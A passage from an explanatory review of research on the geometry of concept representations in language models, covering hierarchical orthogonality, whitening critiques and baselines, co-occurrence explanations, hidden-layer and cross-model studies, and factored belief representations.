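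One test steered the language model Gemma-3-4B toward the third-person form of a verb in a sentence ending "to build and". Ordinary addition of the vector gave substantial probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability directly from words like "maintain" to words like "maintains". The paper proves that dual steering minimizes off-target changes, but the proof assumes a probe that gives the concept's exact probability in every context, which the paper calls a stringent requirement. Like the theorems on hierarchies, the method applies directly only to the softmax layer.

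### Categories as simplices

A category such as {mammal, bird, fish} has one vector for each of its values. Park and colleagues represent the category by the convex hull of these vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages. They show that for a natural category the hull is a simplex, which is a line segment for two values, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four.

Here, a natural category is one whose values the model can give any combination of probabilities. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish all lay on one line, no movement along that line could make fish more likely without changing the odds between mammal and bird. If the vectors form a triangle, moving towards fish, perpendicular to the side between mammal and bird, makes fish more likely and leaves those odds unchanged. The same argument extends step by step to more values.

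Theorem 4 leads to the same result more directly. Suppose that some weighted sum of the three vectors is zero:

c₁ℓ_mammal + c₂ℓ_bird + c₃ℓ_fish = 0.

If we take the dot product with g(dog), the bird and fish terms vanish, leaving c₁‖ℓ_mammal‖² = 0, so c₁ is zero. The same argument with a bird word and a fish word shows that c₂ and c₃ are zero. The vectors are therefore linearly independent, so they cannot lie on one line.

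This shorter argument relies only on the values being mutually exclusive, so it applies equally to an arbitrary collection such as {dog, sandwich, running}. A simplex is therefore not evidence that a category is natural. The argument also implies that at most d mutually exclusive attributes can have exact vectors in d dimensions. The limit for Gemma-2B is 2,048, although each of its 256,000 tokens could count as a separate attribute.

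Together with part (b) of Theorem 8, this gives the paper's overall picture. The triangle for mammal, bird and fish is orthogonal to ℓ_animal, because each of its sides is a difference between two kinds of animal. Lower levels of the hierarchy add more simplices in further orthogonal directions.

### Estimating the vectors for 957 concepts

Park and colleagues tested these predictions on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. They took their concepts from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges these sets from general to specific. Each concept included the words in its own set and in all the sets below it, along with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalized forms. They kept only concepts with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary, which left 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts.

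WordNet is not a perfect tree. When a concept had several parents, Park and colleagues used one of them, and when a parent had only one child, they merged the two. WordNet's subcategories of animal include unfamiliar ones such as chordate, so for their plots of animals and plants, Park and colleagues used word lists they generated with ChatGPT-4 and checked by hand.

To estimate a concept's vector they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, a method that looks for a direction along which a group of words is far from the rest but close together. Let μ be the average of the whitened vectors of the concept's words and C their covariance matrix. Then

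u = C†μ / ‖C†μ‖ and ℓ_w = (u·μ)u,

where C† is a pseudo-inverse, which replaces the inverse when a matrix may not have one. Multiplying by C† gives less weight to directions in which the concept's words differ from each other. The factor u·μ sets the length to the average projection, as Theorem 4 suggests. Because a concept may have far fewer words than the space has dimensions, Park and colleagues estimated C with a shrinkage method, which stabilizes it by pulling it towards a simpler matrix. Using the plain average μ instead gave projections with a larger spread.

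To test whether such vectors exist, Park and colleagues estimated each vector from 70 per cent of the concept's words and projected the other 30 per cent onto it. After scaling, the theory predicts a projection of 1 for words with the attribute and 0 for all others. The held-out words averaged close to 1 for most concepts, and random words averaged close to 0. This is good evidence that the attributes generalize to new words, but an average close to 1 is a weaker result than Theorem 4, which requires every word with the attribute to have the same projection.

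They then measured the cosine between each parent's vector and the difference between child and parent. It was close to zero across the noun hierarchy, as part (a) predicts. The cosine in part (d) was also close to zero, and results were similar for verbs and for LLaMA-3-8B. Without whitening, the cosines in Gemma-2B were not close to zero, so the result depends on the choice of inner product. Critics argue that whitening in a high-dimensional space produces such right angles by default. Park and colleagues tried to address this objection by testing random parents and shuffled word vectors. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds the same pattern in vectors fitted only to how often words occur together, so the pattern is not specific to language models.

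### How far the children move

The theorem is about control, so it matters how much adding a parent contrast's vector changes the child contrast. For three pairs of contrasts in Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues scaled the parent's vector to length 1 and calculated how much adding it changes the log odds between the two sides of each contrast. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of these changes over all pairs of words.

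| Vector added | Change in the parent contrast | Child contrast | Change in the child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant⇒animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal⇒reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid⇒solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal⇒food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist⇒contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete⇒player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average changes in the child contrasts are small, as the theorem predicts. Adding the plant⇒animal vector multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170, but on average it barely changes the odds of a mammal word over a reptile word.

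The spread is less reassuring, because under Theorem 4 it would be zero. A standard deviation of 1.22 means that for many pairs of a mammal word and a reptile word, the odds change by a factor of 3.4 or more, up or down. For comparison, whitening gives the vocabulary a variance of 1 along every direction, so the difference between two random words along any unit vector has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The spreads in the child contrasts range from 1.14 to 1.54, so individual pairs vary about as much as random pairs of words would.

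How much this matters depends on how strongly the vector moves its target. Multiplying the odds of animal over plant by 10 takes a vector of length 0.45, and a shift of one standard deviation then changes the odds between a mammal word and a reptile word by a factor of 1.7. For scientist⇒contestant, a length of 0.16 is enough, and the corresponding factor for athletes and players is only 1.2. Separation is therefore approximate, and better for some concepts than for others.

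Park and colleagues calculated these figures directly from the unembedding vectors, not from text that the model produced. They used concept vectors estimated from the full word lists, so the words in the table are not held out.

Like the earlier tests, these cover only the final layer because the whitening estimate relies on the unembedding vectors. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) reports a similar pattern across layers, with an average cosine of about 0.72 between child and parent and about 0 between the parent and the difference between the two.

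## Whether the measured orthogonality is an artefact

Park and colleagues measured near-zero cosines on WordNet, but these support part (a) of Theorem 8 only if word lists without a hierarchy of meaning would have given a different result. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that whitening and high dimension produce the same geometry for almost any word lists.

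### Emotions, nonsense and untrained vectors

Golechha and colleagues reran the published code with the same settings on new word lists made with ChatGPT. One set of lists sorted emotion words under joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust. Another had five nonsense categories of roughly a hundred unrelated words each, including one that contained "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". They also kept the animal words and replaced the trained unembedding vectors with random ones. In all three cases, the plots looked much like the original plots for animals.

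A reader of the earlier post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* suspected that the random words from ChatGPT were not random enough, and drew tokens at random from Gemma's vocabulary instead. The categories still formed simplices, but the random words lay closer to the centre than the animal words did, and the two-dimensional pattern was less clear.

The plots look alike largely because Park and colleagues estimated the axes from the same words they plotted, as a reader of the later post pointed out. Suppose 100 words have independent random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, each with a squared length of about 2,048, and we use their average as the concept's vector. Each word contributes a hundredth of this average, so its dot product with the average is about 20.5, which is also the average's squared length. After the scaling in Theorem 4, the 100 words have projections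 around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.22, and all other words have projections around 0 with the same spread. The plot therefore separates the two groups cleanly even though the 100 words have nothing in common.

Words that were not used to build the axis are a better test because they have no such advantage. In the held-out test on WordNet, the average projection fell from about 1 to about 0 when Park and colleagues shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. A nonsense category would pass this test only to the extent that its words share some property, such as naming physical objects. The objection therefore undermines the plots of animals but not the held-out test.

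Simplices are even easier to obtain, because three random vectors in 2,048 dimensions practically never lie on one line. Golechha and colleagues add that a random vector almost never falls inside the convex hull of a few others. Kiho Park, the first author of the hierarchy paper, replied that its contribution was to give concept vectors a length, and that the theory also predicts clusters of words at the corners of the simplex. But the plots of these clusters also include the words used in the estimates, so they have the same weakness.

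### Joy and sadness

Golechha and colleagues found that the words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness axis, although they had expected joy and sadness to point in opposite directions. They concluded that the transformation makes it impossible to steer in both directions along a concept.

This result is less damaging than it looks, because under Theorem 4 every word that is not about sadness, including "bliss" and "hammer", has a projection of zero on the sadness vector. Adding or subtracting the contrast vector ℓ_joy − ℓ_sadness can still steer in both directions.

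Park also objected that the plot did not use an estimated vector for joy. Park estimated vectors for sadness and joy from the critics' word lists and found a cosine of 0.22 between them, about ten times the typical value for random vectors in this space. A shared emotion component would explain the positive sign. The cosine between ℓ_sadness and ℓ_sadness − ℓ_joy was 0.68, so these vectors are far from orthogonal, but Theorem 8 doesn't require them to be orthogonal because neither emotion is a kind of the other.

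### What whitening guarantees

The mathematical part of the objection is strongest when a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens. Whitening can then make all the token vectors orthogonal and equally long, provided that they are linearly independent. (Subtracting the mean first changes this slightly. The cosine between any two of k tokens is then −1/(k − 1), which is negligible for a large vocabulary.)

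Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with six tokens, the letters a to f. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and call a alone a "lant". These categories are meaningless, but the relations in Theorem 8 still hold for them. They mistakenly write the blegg vector as the sum of the three token vectors, which gives a dot product with lant − blegg of 1 − 3 = −2. Theorem 4 requires the average of the three, which gives 1/3 − 1/3 = 0.

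Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so they cannot all be orthogonal. Golechha and colleagues argue that most pairs will still be nearly orthogonal, and this is correct. Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the centred token vectors. For two tokens drawn at random, the root-mean-square dot product divided by the average squared length is

√(λ₁² + … + λ_d²) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d).

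This ratio is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, as they are after whitening. It is then 1/√d, the same as for random vectors. By this measure, no other linear transformation brings typical pairs closer to a right angle.

However, most pairs of tokens are unrelated, such as "sandwich" and "diamond". Animal words are a small part of the vocabulary, so their vectors can have much larger cosines with each other without noticeably changing this average. Whitening therefore does not determine the geometry within a real category.

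### Unrelated vectors and nested word lists

Even if all concept vectors were orthogonal, part (a) would fail. Let p and c be orthogonal unit vectors for an unrelated parent and child. Then (c − p)·p = −1 and c − p has length √2, so the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. It is negative because subtracting p makes the difference point partly away from p.

As a control, Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a randomly selected concept. The cosines were far from zero, so high dimension alone doesn't explain the orthogonality measured for true parents.

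The control is informative about only two parts of the theorem. The table compares the cosines for unrelated vectors of equal length with those for nested word lists, where the token vectors are orthonormal and each concept's vector is the average of its words' vectors.

| Part of Theorem 8 | Vectors compared | Unrelated vectors | Nested word lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | parent; child − parent | −0.71 | 0 |
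| (b) | parent; difference between two children | 0 | 0 |
| (c) | difference between two parents; difference between two children | 0 | 0 |
| (d) | parent − grandparent; child − parent | −0.50 | 0 |

Unrelated vectors satisfy parts (b) and (c) by default, so the plots illustrating these parts are weak evidence. Parts (a) and (d), which Park and colleagues used for their large-scale tests on WordNet, were the better choice.

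The last column of the table points to a more serious problem. Suppose a parent has four words and a child has two of them. If the word vectors are orthonormal, the parent's average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the child's is (½, ½, 0, 0). Their dot product is ¼, which is also the squared length of the parent's vector. The dot product of the parent with the difference between child and parent is therefore ¼ − ¼ = 0. The same holds for lists of any size and for arbitrary words.

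Park and colleagues derive this result in an appendix for random vectors that are nearly orthogonal. They also checked it on Gemma-2B by shuffling the unembedding vectors among the tokens. After shuffling, the mammal vectors are an arbitrary subset of an arbitrary set of animal vectors, but the cosines stayed close to zero. The measurement therefore cannot distinguish a hierarchy of meaning from arbitrary nesting when each vector is estimated from the full word list.

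The critics were right about the original evidence. Park acknowledged that the first version of the paper lacked sufficient baselines and wrote that the second version added them.

### Separate samples of words

To break the exact nesting, Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from a separate random sample of 70 per cent of its words, so that the parent's sample lacked some of the child's words. Under this control, the cosines for shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2, while those for the original vectors stayed close to zero. This comparison is the most important in the dispute because only here do the real hierarchy and arbitrary nesting give different cosines.

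A calculation with simple averages shows where a value like −0.2 comes from. Suppose that the parent has 200 words, the child has 50 of them, and all the word vectors are orthonormal. The samples contain 140 and 35 words, and on average they share 24.5. Then

- p·p = 1/140 ≈ 0.0071,
- c·p = 24.5/(140 × 35) = 0.0050,
- (c − p)·p ≈ −0.0021.

The lengths of p and c − p are about 0.085 and 0.160, so the cosine is −0.16. If the child had half of the parent's words instead of a quarter, it would be −0.24. The calculation is only an illustration, because it uses simple averages, while Park and colleagues used a variant of linear discriminant analysis. But it gives values of about the right size without using the words' meanings.

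Park and colleagues stress that −0.2 is a large cosine in this space, and it is about nine times the typical value for random vectors in magnitude. Golechha and colleagues wrote that cosines would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to count as evidence. That standard is too strict when the relevant control has a cosine of −0.2, though it makes sense if everything is orthogonal by default.

The real cosines could stay near zero simply because the words in a category have something in common. If we give all 200 words in the calculation a shared component of squared length 0.1, orthogonal to their individual vectors, two of the words have a cosine of only 0.09. The shared component cancels out of c − p, so (c − p)·p is still about −0.0021. But the parent's vector becomes almost four times as long, so the cosine shrinks from −0.16 to −0.04.

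Park and colleagues have separate evidence that such shared components exist. In the original vectors, siblings such as mammal and bird have similar representations. After shuffling, siblings become nearly orthogonal, while parents and children stay similar because their word lists overlap. Golechha and colleagues regard the plot of these similarities as consistent with what one would expect by default, but that does not explain the similarity between siblings.

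The cosine in this calculation would be close to zero even without a meaningful subcategory, because the child's 50 words had no component of their own and could be any 50 animals. Real subcategories do have their own components, but if these pointed in random directions, they would also be nearly orthogonal to the parent in 2,048 dimensions. The separate samples therefore show that broad categories have a stable common component and that subcategories do not deviate from it systematically along the parent's vector. They do not show that training specifically arranged the subcategories at right angles.

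If a parent's subcategories cover all its words without overlapping, the parent's average is the size-weighted average of theirs. The weighted differences between subcategories and parent then add up to zero, so some subcategories can lean towards the parent only if others lean away. This is exact for simple averages of full word lists and approximate for large samples. How far individual subcategories deviate from zero is therefore informative, but the average over all of them is not.

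### Stronger tests and later replies

The test could be improved by comparing each WordNet concept with a random set of the same number of words from its parent category, repeating the measurement with separate samples. If "fifty random animals" passed as easily as "mammal", a cosine near zero would be evidence for the parent category but not for the subcategory. The paper's controls do not include this comparison.

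The samples could also be disjoint, with the parent's vector estimated from one half of the vocabulary and the child's from the other. The cosine in the calculation with orthonormal words would then be −0.45 for a child with a quarter of the parent's words and −0.58 for one with half. Disjoint samples would separate the shuffled vectors from the real ones more clearly than the 70 per cent samples do.

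The held-out test also needs harder negative examples. Park and colleagues compared held-out words with random words from the vocabulary, few of which name animals. A vector labelled "mammal" that mostly represented animal could pass this test. It would fail if the comparison words were bird words, which should have a projection of zero on the mammal vector under Theorem 4.

The two sides have answered each other only in part. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* criticizes the plots of animals and the similarities between concepts, but does not discuss the separate samples. Golechha and colleagues mentioned in a comment on their earlier post that Park and colleagues had sent them results with much better shuffling controls, but they remained worried about what the geometry means for steering. The slides for Park and colleagues' conference talk in April 2025 repeat the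 shuffled comparison and do not address the untrained vectors. This matters little, because shuffled vectors also contain no information about which words belong together.

In 2026, *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* independently reran the test with separate 70 per cent samples on Gemma-2B, and also applied it to vectors constructed from a formula for how often words occur together. In both cases the cosines were close to zero for true parents and clearly away from zero for randomly chosen ones, so the Gemma-2B result does not depend on one group's analysis. For the constructed vectors, the cosines were not exactly zero even without noise.

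## Where hierarchical geometry comes from and how far it extends

Vectors built only from word counts give the same near-zero cosines as Gemma-2B's, so the geometry may arise without a language model. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, by Andres Nava and Matthieu Wyart, argues that it arises because words that are close together in WordNet tend to occur near each other in text. For example, "tree" occurs near "plant" more often than near "organism", after correcting for how common each word is.

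### From word counts to distances in a tree

Let P_ij be the probability that the words i and j occur close together, and let P_i and P_j be their separate probabilities. If the words were independent, P_ij would equal P_iP_j. Nava and Wyart measure the deviation from independence by

M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_iP_j) / (P_ij + P_iP_j),

which is 0 for independent words and always lies between −2 and 2.

This quantity matters because of word2vec, a widely used method that learns one vector per word from the words around it. Earlier work found that word2vec learns vectors whose dot products approximately reproduce M. The matrix of all dot products between a set of vectors, called their Gram matrix, determines every length and angle, so it fixes the vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

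Nava and Wyart counted how often words appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia. They turned WordNet into a tree and measured the distance d between two words as the number of steps along its branches. On average, M fell roughly exponentially with d, and they fitted the curve f(d) = 1.967·exp(−1.235d). The table converts the curve's values back into ratios of P_ij to P_iP_j.

| Distance | Example | f(d) | Co-occurrence relative to chance |
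|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bird, bird | 1.967 | 120 times |
| 1 | animal, bird | 0.572 | 1.80 times |
| 2 | bird, fish | 0.166 | 1.18 times |
| 3 | plant, bird | 0.048 | 1.05 times |
| 4 | flower, bird | 0.014 | 1.01 times |

The theory assumes that M_ij equals f(d) exactly and ignores the variation between pairs of words at the same distance.

### A tree of seven organisms

The paper's main example is a hierarchy with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, flower and tree below plant, and bird and fish below animal. Its 7 × 7 Gram matrix contains the values in the table.

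An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector of a Gram matrix gives one axis of the embedding, and its eigenvalue is the sum of the words' squared coordinates along that axis. The axes with the largest eigenvalues therefore show the main structure.

The vector with 1 for bird, −1 for fish and 0 for the other five words is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue 1.80. When we multiply it by the matrix, the entry for bird becomes f(0) − f(2) = 1.80 and the entry for fish becomes −1.80. Every other word is equally far from bird and fish, so the two contributions cancel and its entry stays 0. The same calculation works for flower and tree.

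For the split between plants and animals, let plant have the entry a, and let flower and tree each have the entry b. Animal, bird and fish have the opposite values, and organism has 0. The eigenvalue λ must then satisfy

λa = [f(0) − f(2)]a + 2[f(1) − f(3)]b = 1.80a + 1.05b,

λb = [f(1) − f(3)]a + [f(0) + f(2) − 2f(4)]b = 0.52a + 2.11b.

The larger solution is λ = 2.71, with entries of 0.45 for plant and 0.39 each for flower and tree. The entries for all three plant words have the same sign, so this axis separates plants from animals.

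| Eigenvalue | What the axis distinguishes |
|---|---|
| 3.47 | nothing by branch (all seven words have the same sign) |
| 2.71 | plants from animals |
| 1.80 | bird from fish |
| 1.80 | flower from tree |
| 1.73, 1.20, 1.06 | mostly levels of the tree |

The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because more words contribute to it. Without the terms in b, the first equation would give 1.80, the same as for bird and fish. These terms raise the eigenvalue because words on the same side of the split are closer to each other than to words on the other side. Nava and Wyart prove that if every branching in the tree has the same shape, the leading axis for a broad split has an eigenvalue at least as large as that for a split further down. This holds for any positive function that decreases with distance.

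In an earlier study, *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Development in Deep Neural Networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2019) analysed simple linear networks that learn the properties of items, such as that a canary can fly. The networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones because broad distinctions explain more of the variation in these properties. Nava and Wyart point out that this work concerns supervised learning, in which the network is given the correct answers, so it does not apply directly to word vectors learned from raw text.

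### Which right angles are exact

The seven-word tree also shows which parts of Theorem 8 follow from co-occurrence. The difference between bird and fish is exactly orthogonal to the difference between plant and animal, because bird and fish are equally far from plant and equally far from animal. For the same reason, the difference between bird and fish is orthogonal to the average of the animal words. Parts (b) and (c) of the theorem therefore follow from symmetry alone.

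Part (a) holds only approximately. If we represent animal by the average of the vectors for "animal", "bird" and "fish", the squared length of this average is 0.95, but its dot product with "bird" is 0.90. The cosine between the parent and the difference between child and parent is −0.04 rather than zero because the word "animal" is one step from both other words and so lies closer to the average than "bird" or "fish" do. If we use the average of the plant words as a false parent for bird, the cosine is −0.56.

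These figures alone are weak evidence, because averages over nested word lists give cosines near zero even for arbitrary words. The test with separate samples of words is more demanding, and the vectors that Nava and Wyart built from the fitted curve approximately passed it, though their cosines varied more between concepts than those in Gemma-2B.

### Tests on word vectors and Gemma-2B

To test the predicted axes, Nava and Wyart sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, each with three levels of two-way branching. They compared the theoretical Gram matrix for each tree with the measured one. Comparing single eigenvectors would be unreliable, because axes with equal eigenvalues, such as bird/fish and flower/tree, can mix freely. They therefore compared the subspaces spanned by the k leading eigenvectors, using

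g(k) = (1/k)‖UᵀV‖²,

where U and V hold the k leading eigenvectors of the two matrices as columns, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the subspaces are identical and averages k/15 for random ones.

Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembedding vectors scored well above a baseline in which the researchers shuffled vectors among words. They also scored above a stricter baseline that shuffled vectors only within each tree, which rules out the explanation that any 15 related words would fit equally well. The result held without whitening and with a different formula for the decay. Only 21 categories had enough words for 15-word trees, but 144 had enough for seven-word trees, and most of those scored above the stricter baseline.

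The Gemma-2B test is a stronger test of the theory than the word2vec test. Nava and Wyart calculated the word2vec vectors directly from M instead of training the model, so that test mainly checks whether the variation that the theory ignores is small enough to leave the pattern intact. Gemma-2B's vectors come from training on next-token prediction, and the theory was not guaranteed to match them.

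### Origin and use

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry may be useful to the model but that its usefulness does not explain why it arises. Their evidence supports a weaker claim, that word statistics are sufficient to produce it. They acknowledge that extending their theory to transformer training is an open problem. Usefulness and word statistics are also hard to separate as explanations in a language model, because statistics about which words occur together help predict the next word.

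The result weakens one argument for separate control. If near-orthogonal differences between child and parent concepts arise from word counts, finding them in a model is not evidence that training produced a special mechanism to separate the levels of a hierarchy.

The model can still use a structure that comes from word statistics. At the final layer, this happens automatically. If the unembedding vectors of all animal words share a component, adding that component to the activation makes all of these words more likely, whatever the reason they share it. Experiments on activations are needed to determine whether earlier layers represent hierarchies in a similar way and whether the model's output depends on this.

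### Hidden layers

When Nava and Wyart applied their alignment test to the middle layers of Gemma-2B and a small Llama model, the scores were above the baselines but much lower than for the unembedding vectors. They gave the models single words such as "Animal" without context, which may partly explain the lower scores.

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied hidden layers using prompts such as "Osaka is part of". Their hierarchies cover locations, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. Some names, such as "Babe Ruth", span several tokens and so have no single unembedding vector. They kept only cases where the model could identify the correct parent in a multiple-choice question.

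Their method approximates part of the network's computation by a linear map. The input s is the activation for the child ("Osaka") at one layer, and the output is the representation of the parent ("Japan") at a later layer:

R(s) = Ws + b.

The matrix W is the average of the network's derivatives over a set of examples, so it describes how small changes in the child's activation affect the later activation. Sakata and colleagues estimated a separate map for each domain and each level of the hierarchy. They then used an approximate inverse of W to convert each parent's representation into a direction in the space of child activations, such as a vector for "part of Japan".

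They tested these vectors in two ways. In the reading test, they predicted each child's parent by choosing the parent whose vector had the largest dot product with the child's activation. In the intervention test, they subtracted the true parent's vector at every layer and added another parent's vector. They counted this as a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. One intervention changed the model's answer for the Indian city of Silvassa from India to Japan, but another failed to make the model identify LeBron James as a tennis player. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B and compares them with a simpler method that uses the average activation of a parent's children as the parent's vector.

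| Domain | Correct parent read | Successful interventions | Successful interventions with averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 68% | 67% | 42% |
| Research topics | 52% | 35% | 5% |
| People | 89% | 65% | 10% |
| Organizations | 93% | 57% | 7% |
| Organisms | 72% | 57% | 18% |

The last column suggests caution with methods that build concept vectors from averages. For people, the averages identified the correct parent in 47 per cent of cases but changed the answer in only 10 per cent. The learned maps showed a similar gap between reading and control in a larger model, Qwen3 14B. On examples that all four tested models could answer, it reached 80 per cent accuracy for organisms, but only 12 per cent of the interventions succeeded.

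The approximate inverse worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted it to about 150 to 250 of the roughly 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions in the models they studied, which is still far more than one direction. The relevant dimensions also differed between domains. A map learned on one domain could often still recover parents in another, but interventions with it succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. No single set of directions for "one level up" seems to work for both cities and athletes.

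Sakata and colleagues argue that the arrangement of the concept vectors is nevertheless similar across domains. They used a method from topology to compare the shapes of the point clouds without matching individual points. The average distance between two hierarchical domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a hierarchical domain and a set of nouns from ordinary text. The learned maps could account for part of this gap, since the concept vectors had passed through them and the nouns had not.

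These experiments extend the evidence for linear representations of hierarchies to hidden layers, but they do not test hierarchical orthogonality. The measure of success compares only the probabilities of two parent concepts, so an intervention that made the model place Silvassa in Japan could count as successful even if it also changed how the model represents other facts about the city.

### Explaining images with a concept tree

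Some researchers have used hierarchical orthogonality as a design principle. In *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification*, Nguyen, Ding and Vidal (2026) wanted to list the concepts animal, mammal and cat to explain why a system classifies an image as a cat. They started from CLIP, a network that represents images and captions in the same vector space.

Sparse coding, a common approach, approximates the image's vector by a weighted sum of a few concept vectors. The standard algorithm repeatedly picks the concept that best matches the part of the vector not yet accounted for. Because it does not use the hierarchy, it may pick both "animal" and "vehicle" for an image of a cat.

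Nguyen and colleagues replace the concept vectors with differences between children and parents, so that

cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal).

The algorithm starts at the top of the tree and only considers the children of the concepts it has just chosen. To limit the damage from an early mistake, it keeps several candidate paths and returns the one that fits best. Orthogonality should help because it lets the algorithm remove the animal component from an image's vector without disturbing the finer distinctions.

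On three image datasets, the method recovered the correct concepts more reliably than the standard algorithm and other interpretable methods, with similar classification accuracy. It was also more accurate than the other interpretable methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by WordNet categories, when only a few labelled images per class were available. However, the comparison with the standard algorithm changes how the concepts are searched but not their geometry, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to orthogonality.

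The researchers also report that the differences between children and parents in CLIP are nearly orthogonal to the parents, while random pairings are not. Much of this follows from their definitions, since they compute each parent's vector as the average of its children's vectors. If a parent p has two children a and b, then

(a − p)·p = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/4,

which is zero whenever the children's vectors are equally long. With more children, the dot products still add up to zero, as they do for averages over WordNet subcategories, so the measurement is weak evidence about what CLIP learned. For the algorithm this hardly matters, because it can use the right angles whether they come from training or from averaging.

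### Agreement between models

If hierarchical geometry reflects the statistics of the training data, models trained on similar data should share it. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, by Chenming Shang and colleagues, tested 25 vision models and 19 language models for this kind of agreement. It compares displacements, which are differences between two vectors in the same model, such as dog minus cat.

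Two models have different coordinates, so the researchers first reduced each model's vectors to 500 dimensions and whitened them. They found the single rotation or reflection that best matched one model's vectors to the other's on part of the data, and measured agreement on the rest. The table gives the average cosines between the two models' vectors.

| Pair of models | Same displacement | Same concept |
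|---|---|---|
| Two language models | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Two vision models | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.49 | 0.25 |

In a corresponding comparison for individual images and captions, randomly initialized networks had displacement cosines close to zero, so the agreement comes from training. The contrast between the two columns is less informative because the researchers added each model's average vector back before comparing concepts. This average differs between models but cancels out of every displacement.

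The co-occurrence theory may explain the high agreement between language models. Two sets of vectors with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection, which the alignment step removes. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their language models were trained on overlapping web text. Word counts cannot explain the agreement with vision models as directly. For individual images and captions, the displacement cosine between Llama 3 8B and DINO, a vision model trained without captions, was 0.31, about the same as for CLIP.

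The paper links the agreement between models to hierarchical orthogonality within each model. If an image or sentence is a weighted sum of concept vectors, and the displacements between concepts are parallel across models, then displacements between images or sentences should be roughly parallel too. In a simulation with 84 concepts, agreement was highest when the difference between each child concept and its parent was orthogonal to the parent, and it fell as these differences tilted away from orthogonal. The simulation assumes that samples are sums of concepts along a path in the tree, so it shows that the explanation is consistent, but not that it is true of real models.

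Shang and colleagues measured orthogonality in the real models by representing each concept as the average over its members. If a parent's members include those of its children, the near-zero cosines result partly from this averaging. The same applies to the average cosine of −0.30 they found between the differences from the parent to two of its children. When a parent is the average of four children and the four differences are equally long, the average cosine between them must be −1/3. Their control replaced the parent with a random concept and gave a cosine of −0.71, the usual value for unrelated vectors, so it does not address the effect of shared members.

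Further training can change these directions. When the researchers trained CLIP further on ImageNet, the average cosine between old and new displacements in the deep layers fell from 1.0 to 0.72, even though the similarity between the old and new vectors for the same image hardly changed. A steering vector estimated before such training may therefore need to be re-estimated.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied a different kind of displacement, the change in a word's activation when its context changes. They compared a neutral prompt with prompts about, for example, a word's sensory properties or typical situations. Displacements in one model helped predict those in another for held-out words. They also report that the agreement between models on the concepts themselves cannot be reduced to co-occurrence statistics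 and collapses when the context is scrambled. If so, these statistics explain at most part of the geometry of hidden layers.

The displacements also differed considerably from word to word. The leading direction explained only 7 to 15 per cent of this variation, so adding the same vector to every word would only roughly reproduce the effect of a new context.

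## Independent variables in orthogonal subspaces: arguments and controlled experiments

Many variables, such as an object's shape and colour, are not nested the way the concepts animal and mammal are. Nobody has a full list of the independent variables behind a large model's training data, so it is hard to check whether the model represents them separately. Researchers have therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose variables they chose. Two theoretical reasons to expect separate representations are that they take fewer dimensions and that they may help a network deal with combinations it has never seen.

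### The economy of separate beliefs

To predict what comes next, a network often has to estimate hidden variables, which it cannot observe directly. A belief is a probability distribution over the possible values of a hidden variable. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton et al., 2026) compares two ways of storing beliefs about several hidden variables, which it calls factors. A joint representation stores the probability of every combination of values, while a factored representation stores a separate belief about each factor in its own subspace, orthogonal to the others.

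If factor n has dₙ possible values, specifying a belief about it takes dₙ − 1 numbers, because the probabilities add up to one. For N factors, a joint representation needs (d₁ × … × d_N) − 1 dimensions, while a factored one needs (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). With ten binary factors, the joint representation needs 1,023 dimensions and the factored one needs 10.

The saving has a price, which already appears with two binary variables A and B.

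| Joint state | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither | Factored form: P(A), P(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent beliefs | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.8, 0.3 |
| Perfectly correlated | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Uniform | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |

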